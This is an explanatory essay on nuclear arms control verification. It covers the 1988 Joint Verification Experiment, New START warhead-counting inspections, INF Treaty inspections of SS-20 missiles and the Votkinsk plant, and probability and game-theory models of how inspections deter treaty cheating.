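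Officials usually described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But as van der Vink and Paine pointed out, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both being measured at 150 or below was less than one in 1,600, so a cheater could not rely on random error to hide violations.

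An error in the bias correction distorts every estimate from the same site in the same direction, so the Americans could have recorded another hundred Soviet tests without learning more about the error from the P waves. They needed to know the true yield of at least one explosion at Semipalatinsk and to trust that figure.

### Cables at both test sites

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the shaft that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Analysts then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within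 a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, provided the rock was a type the Americans had tested in before.

That condition mattered because CORRTEX also depended on knowing the rock. Van der Vink and Paine cite Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite. Analysts who used 4.5 milliseconds of the cable data estimated yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower window of 3.7 milliseconds gave an average of 60, close to the actual yield, but analysts knew to choose that window only from earlier tests. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the cable's distance from the explosion also changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

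In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods together in a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode a device at its own site while the other side took measurements there. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams brought their own equipment to both tests.

The first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and added that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the test was within the limit. It was probably right, since a true yield of 140 is well within CORRTEX's margin of error. But American officials had been much less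 forgiving when their own uncertain readings put Soviet tests slightly over 150.

The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Reagan announced the same day that the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), but no one had yet had time to compare the methods carefully. Seismologists made the important comparison. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University had already argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Scientific American, January 1987) that Americans generally overestimated Soviet yields. Sykes and Göran Ekström now estimated the Soviet test at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, close to the result obtained at the site.

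### What the visit added

The most concrete gain was a calibration of seismic yield estimates. By the Semipalatinsk formula, an explosion of 113 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.99. An analyst who subtracted the official correction of 0.2 and applied the Nevada formula would have estimated its yield at about 203 kilotons. An on-site figure near 113 is incompatible with that estimate, because even if CORRTEX had underestimated the yield by its full error factor of 1.3, the true yield would have been only about 147. One visit therefore provided strong evidence against the correction on which Washington had based its accusation.

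However, a single explosion could not calibrate the whole test site, because the rock varies within it. Ringdal (1989) used a seismic array in Norway to study Soviet tests and found that in the Shagan River area, where the Soviets set off their larger explosions, the relation between P waves and yield differed between the northeast and the southwest.

Washington might have been able to get its calibration without sending anyone. The Soviets gave it the yields of five past tests under the data exchange, and in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many others. Norwegian instruments had recorded four of the recent tests, and van der Vink and Paine found that the seismic readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy the administration said CORRTEX had.

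These figures came from the government under suspicion. If Moscow had halved all its yields before publishing them, the points would still have fallen on a straight line when plotted against magnitude, and a foreign analyst looking only at P waves would have overestimated the bias at Semipalatinsk. A yield that the Americans had measured themselves shows where the line belongs. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment had reported that many experts doubted the value of declared yields that nobody could validate, and it had suggested using CORRTEX to check them.

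The experiment also gave the two governments shared results that neither could easily dismiss as propaganda or as the product of a secret formula, because each had watched the other measure an explosion whose date and place both knew. In *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2018), Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, cited the experiment as a model for resolving the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. He wrote that "something akin to an exhibition" had resolved a major question of compliance.

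The United States backed away from its accusation soon after the experiment. In June 1988, before the experiment, the head of the American arms control agency told Congress that a Soviet violation was likely. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, the Senate consented unanimously to the treaty in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after Nixon signed it.

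### Was the dispute ever technical?

Van der Vink and Paine think the argument over seismology was largely a cover for an argument over whether to keep testing. In their account, the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want a complete test ban and cast doubt on seismic monitoring to put one off. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it requires preparations beside an announced explosion, and so cannot detect a secret one. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving the administration in 1988, that some of his former colleagues regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". They also note that several reviews had found no technical basis for the charge that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had concluded from its own statistics that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit, and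 told the Senate so in February 1987.

Paine and van der Vink both had a stake in the question. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near Semipalatinsk by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so it cannot count as independent support for their article, although its advisory panel included a former director of the CIA and the former head of the agency's arms control intelligence staff. Their case is still persuasive on the main point, because the charge continued for years after most of the government's own experts had stopped believing it.

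The administration defended measuring at the site on the grounds that CORRTEX was "the most accurate technique available", as Reagan said in an August 1988 statement (Reagan Library, 1988). This was true of the methods then in use, but seismologists could have done much better than an uncertainty factor of two. Combining *n* independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor *K* reduces the factor to *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*, so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could reach roughly that level at Semipalatinsk without calibration, and could come close to CORRTEX's 1.3 with it.

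A better defence is that the seismologists' own plan depended on calibration, and a suspicious government would accept a calibration only if its own people had checked it. Both camps had reason to want American equipment at Semipalatinsk at least once. They disagreed over whether it had to return for every test above 50 kilotons, as the administration proposed, and on that point the critics had the stronger argument. Once the Americans had calibrated the site, seismometers could estimate yields from a distance and would also detect unannounced tests.

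If the dispute was mainly political, the visit may have mattered more. Scientists had offered good evidence of Soviet compliance since the 1970s without changing the official position. A measurement at the Soviet test site, using the administration's preferred method, let officials drop the charge without conceding that their critics had been right. It is hard to say how much credit the visit deserves, because the exchange of data, the published yields and the end of the Cold War all came within about two years of it.

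### Proposals to do it again

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February 2026 that Washington and Moscow should work on a new joint experiment modelled on that of 1988 (Gottemoeller, 2026, *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*). The two sides would put instruments on subcritical experiments instead of exploding nuclear devices. Subcritical experiments use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. China could take part, and later other nuclear powers. The aim would be to agree on what the present moratorium on nuclear testing allows, since governments may understand it differently.

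The United States now suspects China of conducting nuclear tests too small or too well hidden for seismometers to identify. Setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can muffle it, making its low-frequency seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in autumn 2026 to imitate a muffled test and get better at detecting the kind China has allegedly carried out in secret. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration has also been pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

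A repeat of the 1988 measurements would suit the dispute over Chinese testing less well. Moscow never denied setting off the explosions that Washington complained about. The two governments disagreed only about their size, which one good measurement could do much to settle. A joint subcritical experiment could show how each country conducts the work it admits to, and might give American seismologists useful data on Chinese rock if Beijing allowed them to set off a chemical explosion there. But it could not establish whether China had carried out a nuclear test elsewhere.

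## What could be learned only on the ground

At Semipalatinsk, one trusted measurement let seismologists do much of the later work from a distance. Warheads on missiles can't be tracked this way, because a crew can add or remove them under cover and leave little for a satellite to photograph. Lajoie and Govan, the two former heads of the American inspection agency, based the strongest claim for inspectors on this fact. In Defense One they wrote that "discovering some ground truths absolutely requires on-site inspections", and gave New START's count of deployed warheads as the example.

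Russia declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, the Americans added up the numbers, and their inspectors checked a few of them but never counted every warhead. Without inspectors, Washington would still have had a total, but little reason beyond Russia's word to believe it. A well-placed spy might have known the true figure for a base or two, but no government could plan on having such a spy.

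### Why New START needed a count

Under START I, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. That number was usually the most that the type had carried in flight tests. For some new types, the treaty set a minimum by formula. According to the treaty text posted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group, the parties took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (the weight it can send toward a target), divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 110 kilograms would have counted as carrying at least four warheads, since 480 ÷ 110 is about 4.4.

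Under this rule, analysts could do most of the counting from satellite images. They identified the type of missile, counted its launchers and multiplied by the number of warheads assigned to that type. Inspectors looked at warheads only to check that a missile carried no more than that number, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The resulting total could be far from the real one. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the United States was listed with more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

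New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles. If a country had 50 missiles in silos, each able to carry ten warheads, START I would have counted 500 warheads. Under New START the total could be anything from 50 to 500, and the silos would look the same from above. Only the country that owns the missiles can supply the number. New START was the first arms control treaty to require it for each deployed missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011).

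The new rule therefore made the inspectors' job harder. Under START I they had checked whether a load exceeded a ceiling that both governments already knew, but now they had to check whether a figure they had only from the Russians was true. Actual loads mattered only for missiles, because New START counted every bomber as one warhead.

### A Type One inspection, step by step

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure in great detail. Much of it follows START I, whose rules appear in U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*. For a missile in a silo, a warhead count went like this:

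1. The team landed at an agreed airport and named the base it wanted within four hours. No later than an hour after that, the host had to stop missiles and mobile launchers from leaving the base. It also could not open any closed silo door, or start putting warheads on missiles or taking them off.
2. At the base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there was carrying. The inspectors then chose one.
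3. The inspectors checked that their escorts had taken them to the right silo. The host supplied the satellite navigation receivers, but the team had already tested them at two known points, one of which an inspector had picked, and sealed them in a case. The reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of arc, or about 370 metres from north to south.
4. The host opened the silo while the inspectors watched its rim, normally from no more than 50 metres away. The crew could display the warheads in the silo, or detach the missile's front section, which carries them, and take it to another building. In that case the inspectors looked inside the vehicle first and then followed it without losing sight of it. Each member of a small group also had three minutes to look down at the missile and confirm that the whole front section had come off.
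5. The inspectors searched the building for other warheads. The crew then removed the missile's nose covering and put a cover over each warhead, usually out of sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits.
6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section, from no more than five metres away, and count the covered shapes. Afterwards the team could search the room again, to be sure that the crew had not put a warhead aside.

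The host had to give a number for every missile on the base before it knew which one the inspectors would choose, and it could not correct a false number once they had chosen. A count on one missile could therefore test the accuracy of the whole list, though only by sampling it.

Inspectors could also choose a launcher that the host had declared empty. If they found a missile inside, they had the right to count its warheads. Within the base, they could therefore test whether the host had declared everything (completeness) as well as whether its declarations were true (correctness).

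The covers protected the shape of the warheads, which both governments kept secret. Lajoie and Govan call this kind of compromise "managed access". Covers could be rigid, soft or a mixture of the two. Inspectors could measure the rigid ones before the crew fitted them, because a large cover might otherwise have hidden two small warheads.

Sometimes a front section held other objects, and the host had to satisfy the inspectors that these were not nuclear. It could do this with a neutron detector. The escorts first took two readings of the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If *B* is that average, the threshold was

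*B* + 4 × √*B*

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. If two readings beside the object averaged 140 or less, the inspectors recorded it as non-nuclear. Counts of this kind scatter at random by roughly their square root, so a harmless object would fail the test only about once in 30,000 tries.

The two governments used the detector only to show that an object was not a warhead. They did not use it for the count, because New START counted every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile, whatever was inside.

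### What one count was worth

Lajoie and Govan acknowledge in Defense One that inspections have limits, providing "exquisite ground truth at a particular time and a particular place". The freeze on the rest of the base ended as soon as the inspectors had chosen what to inspect. After they left, the host could change the load on the missile they had examined, though it was supposed to update the declaration if it did.

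Ten counts a year may seem very few for a force of several hundred missiles. Ivan Oelrich, a physicist at the Federation of American Scientists whom the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes at length, answered that ten inspections were never meant to produce a statistical picture of the force. They were meant to test the declaration. If a fraction *f* of missiles carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors pick at random, the chance that *n* counts miss all of them is

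(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If Russia overloaded 10 percent of its missiles, ten counts would have about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one. If it overloaded 20 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. A second year of counts would raise the chance in the 10 percent case to 88 percent.

Oelrich thought that a tenth more or fewer weapons would make no discernible military difference. In his example, Russia has 400 deployed missiles and puts two extra warheads on each of 40, gaining 80 warheads, or about 5 percent of the treaty limit. On these assumptions, within two years inspectors would probably find even a violation too small to matter, which is a better result than the phrase "one missile at a time" suggests.

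The calculation depends on inspectors choosing at random from the whole force. They could count warheads on a submarine's missiles only while the submarine was in port, so a cheater could have kept its overloaded submarines at sea as much as possible. Russia also had some warning, because the Americans had to announce an inspection before they flew in. But it learned which base they had chosen only after they landed, and the freeze there began within an hour. These weaknesses matter, but the sampling argument still mostly holds for missiles in silos and on mobile launchers.

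The covers caused trouble on both sides. At a meeting in November 2005, American diplomats repeated that no Trident II, the main American submarine-launched missile, carried more than eight warheads. They noted that the United States had tried to settle concerns about whether inspections could confirm this, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005). Two years later the problem was the cover that Russian crews used for the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. The cover was 2.29 metres long, with a rear ring 1.32 metres across. A statement on the U.S. Department of Defense website records an American understanding that Russia would allow extra measurements, visual checks and the use of seals.

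Both disputes arose under START I, after inspectors had been looking at covered warheads for more than a decade. So even what only inspectors could establish was sometimes less clear than Lajoie and Govan's article implies. Still, the visits allowed the two governments to measure a disputed cover and change the procedure.

The inspections gave no information about warheads in storage, which New START did not limit, or about missiles at sites Russia had never declared, since those missiles had no declared load to check. Oelrich compared the inspections with "our complete lack of knowledge of warhead numbers without inspections". He was close to right about deployed missiles, and after the visits ended the State Department could not determine whether Russia was still within the warhead limit.

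### The SS-20 out of its canister

The INF Treaty banned certain missiles outright, so its inspectors had to recognize a banned missile but did not need to count warheads. The most important of these missiles was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union kept it in a sealed canister, and American analysts had mainly seen it from the outside.

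In the last days of negotiation, a Soviet general told the Americans that Moscow would not provide a photograph of the missile because the Americans would never see one outside its canister, according to a New York Times report among the press clippings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). The Americans insisted, and a picture arrived by wire on the morning of 8 December 1987, the day Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

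The inspectors went further the next summer. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave while running the inspection agency, Lajoie recalled that the Soviets at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became unstable outside the controlled climate. They eventually agreed, and Soviet crews removed a missile and separated its two stages. The Americans measured and weighed each stage with their own equipment.

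Inspectors could weigh a rocket stage, which satellites could not. The more practical gain was a set of dimensions that Washington trusted and could use to recognise other SS-20s. This mattered most at the eliminations, where a government that wanted to keep some missiles could have tried to destroy dummies instead. Satellite images would have shown only a long tube. When the Soviets prepared to destroy the first SS-20s at Kapustin Yar, a test range near Volgograd, they opened both ends of the canisters so that the Americans could take measurements. A rainstorm interrupted the work, and several inspectors climbed into a canister to keep dry. Lajoie, who had been an army attaché in Moscow four years earlier, reflected that he would have been in serious trouble then if anyone had found him within 100 miles of the place.

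### The gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors also needed precise dimensions at the Votkinsk assembly plant, where Americans lived for the next two decades. The plant had assembled SS-20s, and after the ban it continued to assemble the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with three stages. From a distance the two were hard to tell apart. According to the New York City Tribune, a conservative daily whose reports are also in the CIA file, American intelligence distinguished their bases partly by their garages, which were about ten feet longer for the SS-25. Some in Washington suspected that the Soviets were keeping SS-20s in the longer garages. The INF Treaty therefore let the Americans demand, six times a year for the first three years, that the Soviets bring the missiles at an SS-25 base into the open for satellites to photograph.

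Lajoie said that the second stage of the SS-25 was within six inches of being identical to that of the SS-20. The New York Times had reported that the Soviets described the *first* stages as very similar. The accounts may concern different comparisons, or one of them may be mistaken, but either way a missile's outer shape was a poor guide to its type at the factory.

The Americans stayed outside the plant and checked what came out. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared its outline with that of an SS-20. Inspectors stopped every missile railcar, went inside and measured the canister. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet negotiators had first offered to open every thirtieth canister, but the Americans wanted to choose when, because a fixed schedule would have let the factory know in advance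 which canisters would be opened.

Even when a canister was opened, inspectors had difficulty seeing past the third stage to the second, which was the one that worried them. In his talk, Lajoie said that his agency was negotiating over an instrument that could measure the second stage, and would soon ship an X-ray machine to Votkinsk. The aim was to rule out an SS-20 hidden in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. He did not think this likely at the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans were always watching, and he expected the post to become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity".

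American monitors at the Votkinsk factory gate saw every missile that left, so they could check whether the host's declarations were complete as well as correct, at least for that factory and from the day monitoring began. Inspections at bases only sampled missiles that the host had already declared. The gate monitoring mattered for the SS-25 itself under START I, which limited that missile.

Linton Brooks, an American negotiator of START I, later explained that Washington had wanted the gate monitored because it feared that the Soviets would build many spare missiles and launchers and bring them together in a crisis. By 2010 he thought that this had not proved "a genuine worry". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Bush administration left the monitoring out of its November 2008 proposal for a new treaty. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russia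 later rejected American efforts to restore it, so others evidently disagreed with Brooks.

### How many SS-20s were there?

The size of the SS-20 stock was the hardest test of what inspectors could learn. Moscow declared 650 missiles when it signed the INF Treaty. American agencies had been estimating the number for years, and their estimates differed by a factor of two or more.

The New York City Tribune printed the competing figures in early 1988. They call for some caution, because the paper's sources were unnamed officials and Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition to the treaty, was using the same figures against it. But *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), in the Washington Times, reported that Helms had cited classified figures at a hearing from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that allowed for up to 300 more missiles than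 the Soviets had declared. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, agreed at the same hearing that the agencies' estimates varied.

The Soviets destroyed the last of their SS-20s in May 1991, and Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history, puts the total at 654. The small difference from 650 probably arose because the treaty required new figures once it took effect. Set against that total, the American estimates look like this:

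| Estimate | Number of SS-20s | Compared with 654 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 8–16 percent lower |
| CIA and State Department, after the Soviet declaration | 700 | 7 percent higher |
| Draft estimate by the intelligence agencies jointly, 1988 | 950 | 45 percent higher |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 | 53–83 percent higher |
| Highest figure in circulation | 2,250 | more than three times as high |

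Almost all of the spread came from the number of spare missiles the Soviets kept for reloading launchers, which satellites could not see. The deployed force was fairly well known, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 441 missiles in December 1987. The Pentagon had long assumed at least one spare for each launcher, which gives 882 missiles before counting any in depots. The highest estimate assumed four spares per launcher, or five missiles in all, which would give 2,250 missiles for 450 launchers. The Soviet figure of 650 implied only about one spare for every two launchers.

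Any more spares would have been very hard to find from space. The New York City Tribune wrote that, according to intelligence assessments, the United States had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. It also quoted a 1986 working group that had told the director of central intelligence that the U.S. ability to locate and track mobile missiles was limited.

Politics also entered the dispute. According to the same newspaper, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci met the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in January 1988 and asked him to lower his estimate, but the agency head refused because no new intelligence justified the change.

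Inspectors began checking the Soviet figures that July. They had 60 days to visit about 130 sites, and over the next three years they watched the missiles being destroyed. They could confirm that the declared missiles existed, were real SS-20s and had been destroyed. From the middle of 1988 they could also confirm that no new ones were leaving Votkinsk. But they arrived there after the factory had made the SS-20s, so monitoring the gate could not show how many had already left. Such a count would have required the factory's past production records, from which analysts could have subtracted the missiles the Soviets had fired in tests or destroyed.

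The inspections settled whether the Soviet declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. Nitze told the Senate that the treaty could not rule out that the Soviets had hidden some missiles "somewhere within the great expanses of the Soviet Union", and that no verification regime could. In December he had told the National Press Club that even a right to inspect anywhere would have given only some hope of a guarantee, and Washington did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right. He defended the treaty by arguing that hidden missiles would be of little use. The Soviets could not test them, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing, and the missiles would become less reliable every year.

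This argument relies on national technical means (NTM) as much as on inspectors. It also applies better to a total ban than to a limit, because under a limit a crew could train openly with legal missiles and leave the illegal ones in a shed.

Lajoie and Govan claim that inspections can "rebut worst-case estimates". The SS-20 case supports this claim only in part. The high estimates assumed a full set of spare missiles, which would need storage space and handling equipment. Inspectors could test that assumption at the bases because the treaty let them look into any building at a listed site that was large enough to hold a missile. If the spares were not there, anyone who still believed in 1,000 SS-20s had to suppose that the Soviets had moved hundreds of large missiles to secret depots far from the launchers they were meant to reload. That is possible, but much less plausible than the original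 suspicion.

The Soviet figure was also higher than the CIA's estimate. A government planning to hide missiles would have had little reason to declare more than the CIA thought it had, though Moscow may not have known the CIA's estimate. The CIA and the State Department raised their estimate to 700 soon after they saw the declaration, before any inspector had landed. Most of the new information about the size of the stock therefore came from the declaration, which the inspectors then made safer to rely on.

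No hidden SS-20s have publicly come to light since, so 654 was probably close to the true total. This isn't proof, though, because the declared SS-23s had also passed inspection, and undeclared ones later turned up in Eastern Europe.

Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the three sources of information divided the work roughly as follows:

| Matter | What NTM showed | What declarations added | What only inspectors saw |
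|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a deployed missile | The most that its type had carried in flight tests | The number on each missile, under New START | The number of covered warheads on one chosen missile, on one day |
| Size of the SS-20 stock | The deployed missiles, but not the spares | 650 missiles, with their locations | The declared missiles up close |
| Identity of an SS-20 | Its canister, launcher and garages | Its dimensions and a photograph | The bare stages, which inspectors measured and weighed |
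| Missiles leaving Votkinsk | Traffic around the plant, but seldom what it carried | Under New START, 48 hours' notice of each missile | Until 2009, every missile leaving the gate and the inside of some canisters |
| Destruction of SS-20s | Activity at the destruction sites | Which missiles the Soviets would destroy | That the missiles were genuine |
| Undeclared missiles | Possible signs, such as tests, training or a missile in the wrong place | Nothing | Nothing, unless the missile was at a site open to inspection |

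## Whether inspections deterred cheating

Inspections may also prevent cheating, leaving inspectors with no violations to find. Supporters claimed this benefit long before the first missile inspections. In *Arms inspection*, Finkelstein (1962) argued that the threat of detection and subsequent reprisals deters violators.

Inspections could deter cheating in two ways. A cheater might fear that a spot check would find illegal weapons at a declared base. Keeping the weapons away from inspectors would require separate factories, depots and crews, and the cheater might decide that these cost more than the weapons were worth. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee relied on both arguments when it recommended New START in October 2010, saying that strong verification raises both the chance of detection and the cost of avoiding it. The committee observed that the usual standard for verification,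 detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, leaves out deterrence, although the best verification prevents violations.

### The odds of catching a false warhead count

Suppose a country has 300 land-based missiles and a share *f* of them carry more warheads than it declares. Since *n* random checks all miss the cheating with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the chance of catching at least one false load is

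1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At ten checks a year, the odds are:

| Falsely loaded missiles, out of 300 | Chance of catching at least one in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 | 29 percent | 82 percent |
| 30 | 65 percent | more than 99 percent |
| 60 | 89 percent | almost certain |

A country that secretly put extra warheads on ten missiles would probably go undetected in any one year, but it would have to avoid detection every year. Three extra warheads on each missile would add 30 warheads, about 2 percent of the treaty limit. Doing the same with 30 missiles would add 90 warheads, about 6 percent of the limit, but the country would have roughly one chance in three of going undetected for even a year.

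In real inspections, the team chose a base before it chose a missile, so not every missile had an equal chance of being inspected. Suppose one base holds 100 of the 300 missiles, nine smaller bases share the rest, and the cheater puts all 30 false loads at the large one. If inspectors pick among the ten bases at random, each visit has only a 3 percent chance of finding a false load, and the yearly odds of detection fall from 65 to 26 percent. Inspectors could restore the original odds by visiting each base in proportion to the number of missiles it holds.

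The ten visits also had to cover submarine and bomber bases. If four of them went there, the remaining six would have about a 47 percent chance of catching at least one of 30 false loads on land, and about an 18 percent chance if there were only ten.

A cheater could also put its extra warheads on missiles that were away from base. The Senate committee answered that launchers have to come back for maintenance, and that every crew needs its turn in the field. Inspectors could read each missile's identifier, so after a few visits their records would show any launcher that was never at base. But New START did not let inspectors count the warheads on mobile missiles at maintenance facilities. According to the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), Russia might exploit this by declaring many of its mobile missile bases to be maintenance facilities.

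The cheater also had to lie about its warheads, though accounts differ on where. Ivan Oelrich, the physicist who defended the ten inspections, assumed that Russia would list the load of every missile in the data exchange. The Republican minority on the Senate committee wrote that Russia would reveal individual loads only at the base inspectors had just named, and the majority's description of a database with warhead totals for each type of missile fits that reading better. If the minority was right, a cheater could hand over a true list at every base and understate only the national total. Inspectors could not detect this by counting the warheads on one missile. American analysts would have had to add up the lists from many bases and compare the sum with the declared total, while Russia could change the loads between visits.

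### What a cheater stands to gain or lose

Whether a government cheats depends on the odds of detection and on what it would gain if it succeeded and lose if it failed. Lippitz and Strait (1989) analyzed this choice in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, written at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory while Washington was negotiating START I. They started from the common American belief that Moscow would do whatever it could to stop an inspection from exposing a violation, and concluded that inspections might still deter one.

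In their model, the best result for the inspected country is to cheat without any response, which they score as 1. The worst is to comply and face a false accusation, which scores 0. Honest compliance that the other side accepts has a value *c* somewhere between, and cheating that brings a response has a lower value *p*. Let *x* be the chance that the other side responds if the country cheats, and *y* the chance that it makes no accusation if the country complies. Then the country does better by complying when

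*y* × *c* > *x* × *p* + (1 − *x*)

Suppose *c* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.2. To deter cheating, the chance of a response must exceed about 38 percent if honest countries are never falsely accused. If they are falsely accused a tenth of the time, it must exceed 46 percent, because false accusations make honesty less attractive.

With these values, a 65 percent chance of exposure deters a government from falsifying 30 missiles if exposure always brings a response. A 29 percent chance would not deter it from falsifying ten, but ten false loads are also worth less. If successful cheating is only slightly better than compliance (*c* = 0.9), any chance of a response above 12.5 percent is enough to deter it. Inspections are least likely to catch small violations, but a government also has the least to gain from them.

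Lippitz and Strait also found that inspections can weaken deterrence. If satellites spot a banned missile, a government may act on the photographs alone. Once it has the right to inspect, it may feel it needs an inspector's confirmation first, which gives the cheater a chance to refuse entry or to move or hide the missile. But inspectors can follow up weak clues that would never have justified a response, and can clear a country that is complying.

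A made-up case shows how these effects combine. Suppose satellites spot a banned missile in 40 percent of cheating countries and raise a false alarm about 10 percent of honest ones. With *c* at 0.7 and *p* at 0.2, cheating is a slightly better choice than compliance. Now suppose the government inspects before it accuses anyone. Half of the cheaters that satellites caught now escape, which cuts the 40 percent to 20. Satellites also see weaker clues in another 40 percent of cheating countries, and inspectors confirm half of these, which brings the total back to 40. The inspectors catch no more cheaters than the satellites did alone, but they end the false accusations, which makes compliance the better choice.

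Nobody knows the real values of *c* and *p* for Moscow or any other government. Lippitz and Strait wrote that drawing an exact line between deterrence and temptation was impossible and probably inappropriate.

### The price of a hidden force

Lippitz and Strait assumed that concealment raises the cost of factories and of every missile above the treaty limit. They also assumed that each additional missile is worth a little less to its owner than the one before, since a military assigns its first missiles to its most important targets. Satellites already make concealment expensive, for example by forcing a cheater to spread production over a wide area, and inspectors can make it more expensive still.

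Suppose the first illegal missile is worth $99 million to a government, the second $98 million, and so on, and each costs $40 million to build. A government with no need to hide them would build about 60. If hiding each missile from satellites adds $30 million, it would build about 30 and gain $435 million. If hiding each one from inspectors as well adds another $20 million, it would build about ten and gain only $45 million. A secret factory costing $100 million would therefore be worth building if the government had to evade only satellites, but not if it also had to evade inspectors, so inspections would prevent the cheating even if they had little chance of detecting it.

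The Senate committee thought cheating would be a heavy burden for Russia. Based on 15 years of slow production, it judged that Russia was unlikely to have enough spare missiles and launchers to field a militarily significant secret force within the next 10 to 15 years.

The Heritage Foundation's working group thought a hidden force would be easier to run, citing Russia's conduct under START I. Russia had kept mobile SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas for long periods, and had moved some new launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without reporting that they had left. The group concluded that Russia could operate mobile missiles for a long time from places quite unlike their normal bases. This weakens the argument that a secret force needs a complete second set of bases. But neither episode shows that Russia could have kept such a force secret,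 because Washington learned of both practices and Russia eventually admitted inspectors to the site where it had kept the SS-25s.

How hard it is to hide a weapons programme also depends on the weapon. The Soviet Union breached the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by running an enormous weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian research organisation. This cover was easy to maintain because laboratories can serve civilian or military purposes. A mobile intercontinental missile has no civilian equivalent to explain its launcher, crews or training.

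### The dispute over ten checks a year

When New START came before the Senate in 2010, one of the main objections was that it allowed too few inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Delay* (2010), American teams carried out 659 inspections in the 15 years of START I, or about 44 a year, while New START allowed 18 a year. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2010) for 19 December compared 180 inspections over ten years under New START with 600 over fifteen under START I. These comparisons exaggerate the loss. START I allowed 28 short-notice visits a year, so the average of 44 must include other kinds of inspection, some of which took a lot of time and yielded little information. For instance, inspectors spent up to several weeks a year watching missiles being destroyed, while under New START they would check only the result.

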